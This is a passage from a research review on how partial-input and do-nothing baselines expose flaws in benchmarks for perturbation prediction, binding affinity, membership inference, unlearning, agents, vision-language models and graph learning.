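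Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, accept some of these criticisms but point out that the alternatives also have flaws. For example, scoring only the genes that respond most excludes all the genes that a model should predict won't respond. They consider the share of true interactions detected by a model to be a relevant and easily interpreted measure, though it applies only to experiments with pairs of perturbations.

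A second problem with the metrics is that all the perturbed cells may differ from untreated cells in the same way. In one dataset that Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, examined, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of untreated cells. A popular metric, Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and the measured change from untreated cells. Suppose the measured change is a shared shift $s$ plus an effect $u$ specific to the gene, and the two are uncorrelated. A baseline that predicts only $s$ then scores

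$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}}$$

If the shared shift $s$ accounts for 64% of the variance, the baseline scores 0.8 without using any information about which gene the experiment changed. In tests by Viñas Torné and colleagues, the average baseline had the highest Pearson delta on all ten datasets. Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead removes $s$ and the baseline's advantage.

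Such baselines can also benefit from how test cases are selected. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted each measured gene's response by majority vote over the training perturbations. The method was 62–80% accurate on curated benchmarks but failed on the full, unfiltered data.

The software that calculates a score can also distort it. Many models predict a single expression profile per perturbation, and a common evaluation procedure copies that profile to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* that comparing 100 copies with 100 untreated cells can inflate the test statistic more than sevenfold. The error mainly affects one metric, precision, when the list of responding genes is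 long. After limiting its influence, they compared eight methods on six single-gene datasets. The best overall was a fairly simple method, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and here used a public database of gene functions. They ran every method with its default settings, so tuning could change the ranking.

The data may also contain less signal than they seem to. Researchers often estimate the highest achievable score by splitting the cells that received one perturbation into random halves and comparing them. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) shows that this estimate can be too high, because both halves may contain descendants of the same original cells, whose inherited peculiarities look like an effect of the perturbation. The study included target genes that were already inactive in the cells, so interfering with them should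 have had little effect. For these genes, random halves gave an estimated ceiling on the correlation of between 0.22 and 0.46 in the four donors. Comparing cells that received one guide molecule with cells that received a different one for the same gene gave 0.04 or less. A model that scores below the random-half ceiling may therefore have already learned all the signal in the data.

### Newer models against the sum

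In *OCCAM*, Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) retrained four recent models on the same leukemia data and compared them with their own model, OCCAM, on 111 gene pairs. OCCAM is an MLP that trains only on changes to single genes and predicts the result for a pair by applying one change after the other. It also receives information about each gene from text, protein sequences and known gene networks. In the last column, 1 means the prediction is always closer to the correct pair's result than to any other pair's, and 0.5 is chance.

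| Method | Pearson delta | Average error | Identifying the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCCAM | 0.853 | 0.0123 | 0.896 |
| Sum of single effects | 0.833 | 0.0147 | 0.929 |
| TxPert | 0.781 | 0.0165 | 0.835 |
| CellFlow | 0.726 | 0.0156 | 0.816 |
| STATE | 0.666 | 0.0177 | 0.794 |
| PerturbDiff | 0.625 | 0.0196 | 0.718 |
| Average training effect | 0.455 | 0.0182 | 0.507 |

The sum beats the four retrained models on all three measures. OCCAM beats the sum on two, but only part of that lead is likely to come from interactions. OCCAM leads by 0.026 in Pearson delta on the 36 pairs that fit the sum least well, and still leads by 0.013 on the 36 that fit it best, where there is little interaction to find. Adding two measured effects also adds their measurement errors, which a trained model can smooth out.

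A larger study, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that additive and linear baselines often beat more complex models when the training data included one or both of the single effects. But one deep learning model, PerturbNet, was much better than the others at identifying which genes respond.

An average over all perturbations may also hide real progress. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* reports that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of cases, and that deep learning models do better on the 30% where the baselines fail. The models identify which genes respond in those cases and in which direction, but not how strongly. Choosing cases where a baseline fails favors any other method, so the reported gain may overstate the models' advantage.

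### Does a drug model need both the drug and the protein?

A drug molecule, or ligand, usually works by binding to a protein. Predicting how tightly it binds should require information about both, since the same ligand can bind tightly to one protein and hardly at all to another. The natural partial-input baselines are therefore a model given only the ligand and a model given only the protein.

DUD-E tests whether models can distinguish known binders from decoys, molecules presumed not to bind. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that neural networks scored highly on DUD-E because of biases in how its molecules were chosen, not because they had learned how ligands and proteins interact. A model can detect such biases from the ligand alone.

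PDBbind, a database of protein–ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, has a different problem. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* notes that all of the proteins and a third of the ligands in PDBbind's usual test set also appear in the training data, although none of the complexes do. The test set is also small. *GRIPHIN* reports that it has 290 complexes and 58 proteins, an average of five complexes per protein.

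A protein-only model could exploit this by memorizing how tightly each protein usually binds. Suppose the test has two proteins with five ligands each, and higher numbers mean tighter binding. The true values are 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9 for the first protein and 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 for the second. A model that has seen both proteins in training might predict 8 for every ligand of the first and 5 for every ligand of the second. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with the true values, yet it can't tell which ligand is best for either protein, which is what a drug designer wants to know. (These values are invented.)

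In this example, the model succeeds because of leakage between the training and test data, and it would have no memorized data to use for a new protein. Even without leakage, a dataset can fail to require a model to combine information about the protein and the ligand. If heavier ligands always bound more tightly to every protein, for instance, a ligand-only model would do well even on entirely new molecules. To distinguish these faults, one can train the single-source baselines on the usual split and again on a split where no test molecule is similar to a training molecule. If their scores fall sharply on the second split, they depended on leakage. If their scores stay close to that of a model given both protein and ligand, the dataset doesn't require combining the two.

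Graber and colleagues (2025) made such a split, called CleanSplit, in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*. They removed training complexes that were too similar to test complexes, and near-duplicates within the training data. Leading models performed substantially worse on the test set when retrained on CleanSplit, while the group's own GNN still did well. This is strong evidence that leakage had inflated the earlier results, though some of the drop could come from having less training data. Retraining on a random subset of the same size would measure that effect. The drop doesn't show whether the models combine ligand and protein information, because leakage can also help a model that uses both.

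In *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2024), Li, Guan and colleagues had already divided the database by protein and ligand similarity and retrained four prediction methods. They also built a separate test set from complexes published since 2020. Researchers have since reported results for newer models, including GRIPHIN, on both cleaned splits.

### Detecting training data without looking at the model

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. It usually relies on the model's behavior, since a model may assign higher probability to the words of a text it was trained on. These attacks could be used to find copyrighted material in training data or to check whether information has been removed from a model. A benchmark for them contains members, which were in the training data, and non-members, which were not.

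A benchmark for membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, should require access to the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested this with "blind" attacks, which read the texts but never query the model. These simple attacks could reliably separate members from non-members in the datasets used to evaluate attacks on foundation models. Das, Zhang and Tramèr conclude that these evaluations can't be trusted, and that the best published attacks may not extract any membership information.

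Differences between the two groups of texts make this possible. Companies seldom disclose exactly what their models trained on, so an easy way to find certain non-members is to collect texts written after training ended. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 members from before 2023 and 1,000 non-members from later, and half of the later texts mention a date in 2023 or after. A rule that labels those texts non-members and all others members gets 1,500 of 2,000 right. An attack that scored 70% on this benchmark would do worse than a rule that knows nothing about the model. (These numbers are invented.)

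The attack might still have used information from the model, just as a GNN may use edges on a dataset that doesn't require them. A better test uses a model whose training data are known. If its developers randomly split one collection of texts before training and train on only one part, the two parts differ only by chance. A blind attack should then score about 50%, and a membership attack that reliably scores higher must be getting information from the model.

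### Has a model lost hazardous knowledge?

Das, Zhang and Tramèr warn against relying on these attacks to check unlearning, which means training a model to lose certain knowledge while keeping its other abilities. A more common check is to ask the model questions about that knowledge. WMDP does this with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) counts 3,668 questions in WMDP: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

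*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the usual assumption that accuracy near 25% indicates successful unlearning, because each question has four options. But as with other multiple-choice tests, the options may contain clues that let a model without the knowledge do better than guessing.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) provides some evidence of this in its analysis of 28 cybersecurity questions. After unlearning, the researchers retrained the model to try to restore the knowledge, a standard test of whether unlearning lasts. Accuracy rose on 21 of the questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 (52%), compared with one of the other seven (14%), so the model may have regained a habit of choosing detailed answers rather than the knowledge itself. However,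 chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. Always choosing the longest option would score 43% across all 28 questions.

Clues of this kind change what a score means. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a model scores 65% before unlearning and 40% afterwards, and would also score 40% if it saw the options alone. The 15 points above chance are then no evidence that it kept the knowledge. If further training brings it down to 25%, it has probably also lost some ability to use clues, or learned to answer these questions badly. A more suitable target is the score the same model gets from the options alone, measured both before and after unlearning. Matching that target would still show only that the model no longer benefits from the questions in this format. The model might still be able to give the answers in its own words, and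 *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) observes that claims about removing capabilities have mostly relied on multiple-choice tests.

A model may also keep a high score because it learned the answers from sources other than the texts chosen for forgetting. WMDP comes with texts that represent what a model should forget. *SHRED* (2026) searched these texts for the longer words of each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared for 46.1% of cybersecurity questions and 92.9% of biology questions, but many of the matches were coincidental. A word search can also miss a fact that the texts express differently. Even so, the cybersecurity result suggests that a model could forget everything in those texts and still answer many of the questions.

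*RepSelect* (2026) keeps only the questions best suited to testing targeted unlearning, about 15% of those in each subject (189 in biology and 298 in cybersecurity). It also changes the score to the probability that the model gives to the words of the correct answer, so the result depends less on the wrong options.

### Agents that score points by doing nothing

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as changing a booking or editing a file. Many agent benchmarks score an agent by checking the final state of a database or computer. The simplest baseline is an agent that takes no action and gives no answer. It is like a classifier that ignores its input, and we would expect it to score zero.

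Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, counts some empty responses as successes. When a customer asks for something the rules forbid, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

Suppose 30 of 100 tasks call for no change. The do-nothing agent scores 30%. A real agent that completes 25 of the other 70 tasks but wrongly grants every forbidden request scores 25%, so it ranks lower even though only it can help a customer. Making it more reluctant to act could raise its score even as it completed fewer bookings.

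Separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't are more informative than subtracting the do-nothing score from every result. Subtraction would not fix this problem, because the real agent here gets its points on different tasks from the do-nothing agent. For tasks that require no change, the scoring can also require the agent to tell the customer that the request isn't allowed, which an empty response can't do.

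## What follows when a model given only part of the input succeeds, or fails?

The points a do-nothing agent collects clearly don't reflect skill. Most partial-input results are harder to interpret, because the conclusion depends on the full model's score as well as the baseline's.

### Four possible results

In this table, "high" means well above chance and "low" means close to it.

| Baseline | Full model | What follows | What does not follow |
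|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Many items don't require the withheld source, so the full model's score is weak evidence that it can combine sources | That the full model ignores the withheld source |
| High | Low | The full model has failed to use information it has, since it could match the baseline by ignoring the rest | That the dataset is too hard |
| Low | High | The withheld source helps, and this baseline found no shortcut in its part of the input | That the task needs both sources, or that the full model solves it as intended |
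| Low | Low | None of the models tested can do the task | That the task needs both sources |

Most results fall between these extremes. On the inference dataset SNLI, for example, hypothesis-only models score about 70% and models given the full input score about 90%, so the first row applies to some items and the third row to others.

The second row usually indicates a training problem, as with the bAbI task where a model scored 60% without the question and 39% with it. In the third row, the withheld source may be enough by itself, which can only be checked with a second baseline given only that source.

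The fourth row is easy to misread as a sign of quality, for instance on graph datasets where every method scores poorly. The items may be too hard for current models, the labels may be noise, or the answer key may be wrong. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, show how this affects single items. They ran three vision-language models on the 1,500 items of MMStar, with and without the images. On 303 items, the models' average accuracy was the same both ways. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of those items and right both times on only 26, so the equal accuracy doesn't show that a fifth of the benchmark can be solved without its images.

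Some ties also happen by luck. To estimate how many, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results among the items 999 times and counted the ties. On average, 17.0% of items tied after shuffling, compared with 20.2% in the real data. The 3.2-point excess was concentrated in mathematics and in science and technology, where background knowledge could replace the image. The excess could also come from items that these models find hard with or without an image.

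A wrong answer key can also produce low scores. On 134 items, every readable answer was the same option, which the key marked as wrong. These items are worth checking by hand, but the agreement doesn't prove the key is wrong, because models make similar mistakes. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling.

### Shortcuts that need the whole input

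A low baseline score rules out only the shortcuts that the baseline could have found. Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI with trivial shortcuts that a hypothesis-only model can't detect. For the first, they made three copies of each item, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model gets three identical inputs with different answers and can't beat chance, while a model given the full input can read the answer from the premise.

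A premise-only baseline would expose that shortcut immediately, so the second version splits the clue between the two sentences. Each premise gets one of three code words (A, C or E) and each hypothesis gets one of three others (B, D or F). The pair determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
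| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every label appears once in each row and once in each column, so a single code word gives no information about the label. If the dataset consists only of these nine pairs, both partial-input baselines score at chance and a model that memorizes the table scores 100%. In the information decomposition, all 1.58 bits about the label are synergy. A dataset can therefore require a model to combine its sources without requiring it to understand language.

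To look for such patterns in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model, the language model BERT, one extra word, the last noun of the premise. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the extra noun and 88.3% with the full premise. They report that the noun let the model solve 15% of the "hard" items, those it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. This matches the net gain of 4.5 points divided by the 29.9% of items that were hard. If the noun also caused new errors, the model must have solved more than 15% of the hard items.

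One of these items has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis that the boy is crying. Given only "camera" and the hypothesis, the model correctly answered "contradiction". In the training data, people near a camera are often smiling, and hypotheses that say they are crying contradict the premise. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word would seem useless to a person. That is debatable, since people tend to smile for cameras and the noun is part of the premise. But a single noun supplied about a quarter of the 18 points that the whole premise adds, so not all of those points are evidence of careful reading.

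### A warning about the full model

A high baseline score doesn't show how the full model reaches its answers. In the experiment described in the first section, Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises of SNLI items that a cruder model had answered correctly, and the full model mostly changed its answers as it should. A second person labeled the edited items without seeing the intended answers, and the two sets of labels agreed well beyond chance.

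The other half of the test, also 300 items, came from a task in which a model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, a new sentence saying that he is browsing a menu makes the hypothesis less likely. A model that saw only the new sentence scored 65%, and a model that saw the full input scored 82%. Srikanth and Rudinger kept the new sentence and edited the hypothesis so that the correct answer flipped. The full-input model gave the new correct answer about 75% of the time.

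They also ran a simple word-based model on the full text. It scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24% on the others. Low scores were likely because they had chosen items that either this model or the partial-input model originally got right, and the edits changed the correct answers. Still, the scores make it unlikely that the edits introduced obvious new word clues that RoBERTa could have used instead of the context.

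Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a full model might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that it is. Sometimes the suspicion is right. *NepOOC-M* (2026) presents a Nepali and English benchmark for detecting captions that misrepresent an image. A text-only model scored 94.65 out of 100, and the same language model combined with an image network scored 94.56. When the researchers gave the trained combined model black images, or swapped the images between items, at most one of its 228 answers changed. Both this model and RoBERTa had competitive partial-input baselines, and only changing the input withheld from those baselines revealed that RoBERTa used it and the combined model didn't.

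### How many items does a blind score represent?

If a blind model scores 40% on items with four options, correcting for guessing gives (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20% of items. This is the same correction that turned 39% on MMLU into 19% of items. *None of the Others* (2025) uses this calculation, which it calls Cohen's kappa, to compare exams with different numbers of options.

The result depends on the assumption that the model either knows the answer or guesses with equal odds among all four options. At least two other kinds of behavior would also produce a score of 40%:

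| Behavior | Share of items known | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 20% of the answers and guesses on the rest | 20% | 40% |
| Knows no answers, but rules out two wrong options on 60% of the items | 0% | 40% |
| Knows 30% of the answers, but misleading clues reduce its success on the rest to one in seven | 30% | 40% |

The corrected figure therefore summarizes how far the model scores above chance, and it can be read as a count of solvable items only if the assumption holds.

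Other scoring rules can separate some of these cases. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests several, including negative marking, where a model gets one point for a correct answer, loses a third of a point for a wrong one and gets nothing if it abstains. With four options, random guessing gains zero points on average. A model that never abstains would score 0.40 − 0.60/3 = 0.20 in the example, the same as the corrected figure, so the penalty adds information only if the model abstains when its confidence is low. The GPT-5 models in the experiments rarely did. Asking models which options are wrong is more useful because it would reveal partial knowledge like that in the second row.

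### Asking the same question three times

Repeated attempts can help distinguish luck from a stable ability. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about images and videos that most people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. Guo and colleagues then removed the images and videos and ran GPT-6 Astra three times on every question. It scored 6.6% on average, answering 67 questions correctly at least once but only four all three times.

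The three figures amount to 12.8%, 6.6% and 0.8% of the benchmark, so the choice of figure matters a great deal. The "at least once" figure rises with every extra attempt. A random guesser on four-option questions would be right at least once in three attempts 58% of the time, but right all three times only 1.6% of the time.

Guo and colleagues attribute most of the passes to guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. Their numbers support this. An average of 6.6% means about 103 passes in total, which implies that the model passed roughly 35 questions once and 28 twice. If it had guessed on 85 questions with a 40% chance of success each time, we would expect it to pass about 37 once, 24 twice and five all three times. Those counts are close to the implied ones, though other mixtures of guessing and knowledge could also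 fit.

The true blind score may be higher than 6.6%, because the prompt for this test told the model not to guess if it lacked information. Consistent results also don't prove knowledge, since a model that answers "no" to every yes-or-no question will pass the same questions every time. Ovcharov shuffled the answer options in the Ukrainian judges' exam, which guards against such habits, but this isn't possible when there are no options to shuffle.

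### Stronger baselines, training and refusals

A baseline's failure is less informative when the baseline is weak, which is the weak-probe problem from the discussion of usable information. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better on multiple-choice items without seeing the question. A benchmark that one generation of models can't solve from partial input may therefore be solvable by the next. Brown and colleagues also warn that even the strongest partial-input baseline can't detect a shortcut that involves the withheld part of the input.

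Training a blind baseline can reveal shortcuts that prompting misses, as it did on VSI-Bench. A trained baseline is the better guide when developers may have trained the evaluated models on data from the same source or templates, but if those models have never seen similar items, prompting a blind model is the closer comparison.

Prompted models can also refuse to answer, which a trained classifier can't do. Degtiarev and colleagues found that gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer on 67.5% of the MMStar items they tested without images, compared with 10.3% when the images were included. Ristretto-3B, a small open model, failed to answer only 1.1% without the images. If refusals count as errors, the same benchmark will seem to depend more on its images when the model tested without them refuses more often.

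A model that refuses to answer without the image can be asked again and allowed to guess. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, did this with 260 items that GPT-5 had refused to answer without the image. GPT-5 then scored 25.0%, where chance was about 20%. The paper concludes that the refusals reflected real uncertainty. That is broadly right, but with so few items the gap is about two standard errors, so GPT-5 may have been able to answer a few of them without the image.

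The answer options and the instructions also affect the score. When Balepur and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option in their 2025 tests without the question, GPT-5 Mini's score on the school science benchmark ARC fell from 52.9% to 48.5%. This was still far above the 25% expected from guessing among the original options.

### When the remaining input contains the missing information

Removing part of the input doesn't always remove the information in it. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* asks what process created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing", which already describes the most important part of the picture. The blind model, which wasn't shown the picture, answered that it was a flash flood and invented uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence.

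*KMMMU* (2026) presents a Korean benchmark of questions with images from many academic subjects, and reviews 60 items that GPT-5 Mini answered correctly from the text alone. In some, the text stated most of the conditions that determined the answer, and the image only illustrated them. In others, the model could rely on subject knowledge, eliminate options or reconstruct a standard diagram from the form of the answers. The neighbor counts used as features in COLLAB are a similar case.

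In such cases, the baseline's success shows that the model didn't need the separate image or list of edges, but the information in them may still be relevant to the task. A student who solves a geometry problem from a full written description doesn't need the drawing but still has to reason about the triangle.

### Is background knowledge cheating?

People can also answer questions about a text without seeing it, and psychologists argued in the 1990s over what this meant for the SAT, the American college admission test. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues removed the passages and found that undergraduates still scored well above chance. Students who did better without the passages also tended to have higher verbal SAT scores. The researchers concluded that the task substantially measured things unrelated to reading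 comprehension.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked able students how they answered the questions without the passage. The most common strategies were to choose answers consistent with the other questions and to reconstruct the passage's main theme from the whole set. These strategies worked better than ones less related to reading. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that students guessed better when there were more questions about the missing passage. They argued that people look for a coherent theme with or without the passage, and that the SAT reading test is probably valid.

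The correlation with verbal scores could mean either that the test measures something other than reading or that reconstructing a passage takes the same skills as reading one. Freedle and Kostin reported in 1994 that features of the passages explained much of the variation in item difficulty, sometimes more than half. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from the first group, restates the finding that many items can be answered without the passage. Both findings can be true, because readers may use a passage they don't strictly need, as RoBERTa used the premises.

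The same dispute has returned with language models. *Competency Problems* (Gardner et al., 2021) proposes that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry information about the answer. The word "amazing" usually signals a positive review, but a model that understands language should use the whole sentence, since "not amazing" means something else. By this standard, the data is flawed if one word alone helps at all to predict the answer.

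Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that this standard has no natural stopping point. A dataset with the phrases "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good" satisfies it, because each word appears equally often with positive and negative labels. But a model can still memorize the four phrases without learning what "not" means. Balancing word pairs as well would remove that shortcut, along with the signal needed to learn the task. They also argue that defaults are part of understanding language. Someone who asks who the president is, without giving a year, usually means the current one, and a model that hadn't learned such defaults would be worse at conversation. They would still prefer models to recognize when the context is insufficient, and then to abstain or ask.

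Eisenstein (2022) takes a middle position in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Almost every feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, so a correlation alone can't identify a problem. Whether a feature predicts the label also doesn't determine whether changing it would change the label. Deciding which correlations are a problem therefore takes knowledge of the subject.

Chandak and colleagues treat a model's success on multiple-choice tests without seeing the question as a flaw of the format. Balepur and colleagues consider it less of a problem when the model infers the missing question. On MMLU, the question the model guessed matched the original in meaning 77% of the time when the model chose the right answer, and 13% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

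Which side is right depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A model that infers the missing question and then answers it uses some knowledge of school science, so its success is some evidence that it knows the subject. The same success counts against the benchmark if the benchmark is meant to show that the model reads questions carefully. To test whether a model can judge height from a video, a half-height refrigerator is better than an ordinary one, because guessing the usual height would give the wrong answer.

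## How do items that a baseline can solve distort claims of progress?

Developers usually present a new model's benchmark score next to the scores of earlier models. Items that a partial-input baseline can solve raise all of these scores, and they can also distort the comparison between them. If a share $w$ of the items are baseline-solvable, a model's accuracy is a weighted sum:

$$\text{accuracy} = w \cdot a_s + (1 - w) \cdot a_r$$

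where $a_s$ is its accuracy on the baseline-solvable items and $a_r$ its accuracy on the remaining ones. Only $a_r$ is evidence that the model can combine information sources. An improvement in either part raises the total.

### Three models and 1,000 items

Suppose a baseline can solve 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and three models score as follows. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Model | 600 baseline-solvable items | 400 remaining items | Overall |
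|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% (570 correct) | 30% (120 correct) | 69.0% |
| B | 99% (594 correct) | 31% (124 correct) | 71.8% |
| C | 90% (540 correct) | 40% (160 correct) | 70.0% |

B gets 28 more items right than A, but 24 of them can be answered without combining sources. If B's developers presented their 2.8-point lead as progress in combining sources, only 0.4 points of it would support that claim, and a difference of four items in 400 could easily be luck.

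C is the best model on the items the baseline cannot solve, which are the ones that matter for this claim, but it ranks second overall, behind B. It leads B by nine points on those items and trails by nine points on the baseline-solvable ones. Because there are more baseline-solvable items, C gets 36 more of the first group right than B but 54 fewer of the second. With 500 items in each group, the two models would tie at 65%.

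Baseline-solvable items can also hide progress. A model that matched B on the 600 items and C on the 400 would be nine points better than B at the harder task, but its overall score would be only 3.6 points higher.

Someone who just wants correct answers to questions like these should still choose B.

### Nearly the same gain without the videos

VSI-Bench, the set of questions about videos of rooms, is a real example. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates. The questions were about scenes set aside for training, so the model did not see the test answers. The table gives the model's scores on VSI-Bench with and without the videos. The vision-blind gap is the difference between these scores.

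| | With video | Without video | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

Patterns in the questions and answers alone can produce a gain of 18.8 points. A paper that reported only the scores with video could still present the 20.4-point gain as a large advance in spatial reasoning.

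The model may still have learned something about space. It might have become better at judging sizes from the videos, but it could also answer the same questions from the patterns, and these scores can't distinguish the two. After Brown and colleagues removed many of the most predictable questions, the same training helped clearly more with the videos than without them.

### Do gains from language models on graphs survive?

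In graph research, the usual claim is that a new method beats older ones that need less compute. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, checked this for methods that use language models to classify nodes with texts attached. The check covers three recent studies whose data splits Podstawski could recover or reconstruct. Together they include 24 tasks on 14 datasets, among them citation networks, linked web pages, Amazon products and social networks.

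On these splits, Podstawski ran four baselines that need little compute. Two ignore the edges. They are a linear classifier on TF-IDF features (word counts with more weight on rarer words) and an MLP on the output of an existing text-embedding model. The other two use the edges. One spreads the TF-IDF features to neighboring nodes before applying a linear classifier. The other, Correct & Smooth, starts with the first classifier's predictions and adjusts them by spreading that classifier's known errors and the training labels along the edges.

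Podstawski ran 50 trials per baseline to find good settings and chose among them by validation accuracy only. The comparison score was the highest average the original paper reported for any method with a language model on that task. A significance test was possible for 22 of the 24 tasks, because one study gave no measure of spread for the other two.

| Baseline | Uses edges | Median shortfall | Within 3 points or better | Significantly worse | Significantly better |
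|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | no | 5.5 points | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| TF-IDF with neighbors | yes | 3.0 points | 12 of 24 | 16 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Correct & Smooth | yes | 2.3 points | 15 of 24 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| MLP on text embeddings | no | 2.8 points | 12 of 24 | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Twelve of the 22 gains remain statistically significant against Correct & Smooth. Four of those 12 are smaller than three points, and the other eight are larger. The largest, at nearly 11 points, are on Reddit. The difference was not significant on another nine tasks, but that doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

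The comparison is demanding because it sets one fixed baseline against the best of several published methods. But Podstawski took the published scores as given, and some may be too high. The released code for one of the three studies selects settings by test-set accuracy. In a reconstruction with simpler models, this raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and at most 0.9. If the effect is similar in the full method, it is too small to explain the larger gains.

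The edges clearly helped on Amazon Photo and Computers. In the setting with fewer labels, the baselines without edges scored between 65% and 75%, while Correct & Smooth scored 84.5% and 88.0%. The best methods with language models scored only slightly higher, at 86.5% and 89.5%. These two datasets support a claim that combining text and edges is useful, but they offer little reason to add a language model. The results also add to the doubts about Petkar and colleagues' description of such datasets as "semantically sufficient". On an Amazon ratings dataset, by contrast, plain TF-IDF without edges scored 55.2%, higher than the 52.3% of the best method with a language model.

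Podstawski also found a likely reason for Petkar and colleagues' suspiciously low text-only score of 28.7% on Cora. Their released code takes each paper's text from one copy of the dataset and its label from another, which lists the papers in a different order. The labels in the two copies match for only 18.4% of the papers. A linear classifier on TF-IDF features scored 29.1% with this pairing and 80.9% with the correct one. Podstawski could not establish that this code produced the published score, but the two scores are close. If the graph encoder took its features from the same copy as the labels, the error would have affected only the text, making the graph look far more necessary than it is.

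### The record of 885 papers

Ritzert (2026) looked for such problems across the field in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*. A language model extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, and a website lists them by dataset.

For each paper, Ritzert compared the best non-MLP result with the best MLP result in the whole collection. On Cornell, a small network of university web pages, the MLP result was higher for 57.3% of the papers. MLPs were also hard to beat on Texas, Wisconsin, Actor, PubMed and two co-authorship networks. This comparison favors the MLP, because the best of many published results is likely to be a lucky one, and the papers may have used different splits. But in Podstawski's results on Cornell, where the methods shared a split, the MLP on text embeddings still scored higher than the best method with a language model (80.7% vs. 77.6%),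 although the difference was not significant.

Researchers still use these datasets. Older datasets such as Cornell and Texas, in which connected nodes tend to have different labels, appear in 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five groups of benchmarks. They were the second most common group, and their share has been rising. Use of the TU collection, which includes Enzymes and Proteins, has been falling.

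Many papers also compare their models with outdated baseline scores, as happened with the badly tuned MLP on Amazon Computers. In 67.1% of papers, at least one method scored significantly below a result that another paper had already published for it. In 38.5% of the cases where a better score was available, using it would have closed at least half of the gap between that method and the best known result. These figures assume that methods with the same name are comparable, and Ritzert did not correct for the large number of comparisons. In a check of ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the extraction missed about a third of the results.

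About one paper in five still gives no standard deviations, so readers can't judge whether a small lead is reliable. Even a comparison over several datasets may not show whether one model is better. *GraphNetz* (2026) ranked four graph encoders on ten tasks, and the largest difference in average rank was 0.80, below the 1.48 needed for significance.

### Are weak graph datasets still useful?

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that graph learning will lose relevance unless it changes its benchmarks. They object that popular datasets have little connection to important applications, and that the graphs often describe the data poorly. For example, two-dimensional molecular graphs leave out the atoms' positions in space, and traffic datasets connect road sensors using an arbitrary distance threshold. They would prefer problems that are naturally graphs,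 such as route planning, relational databases and chip design.

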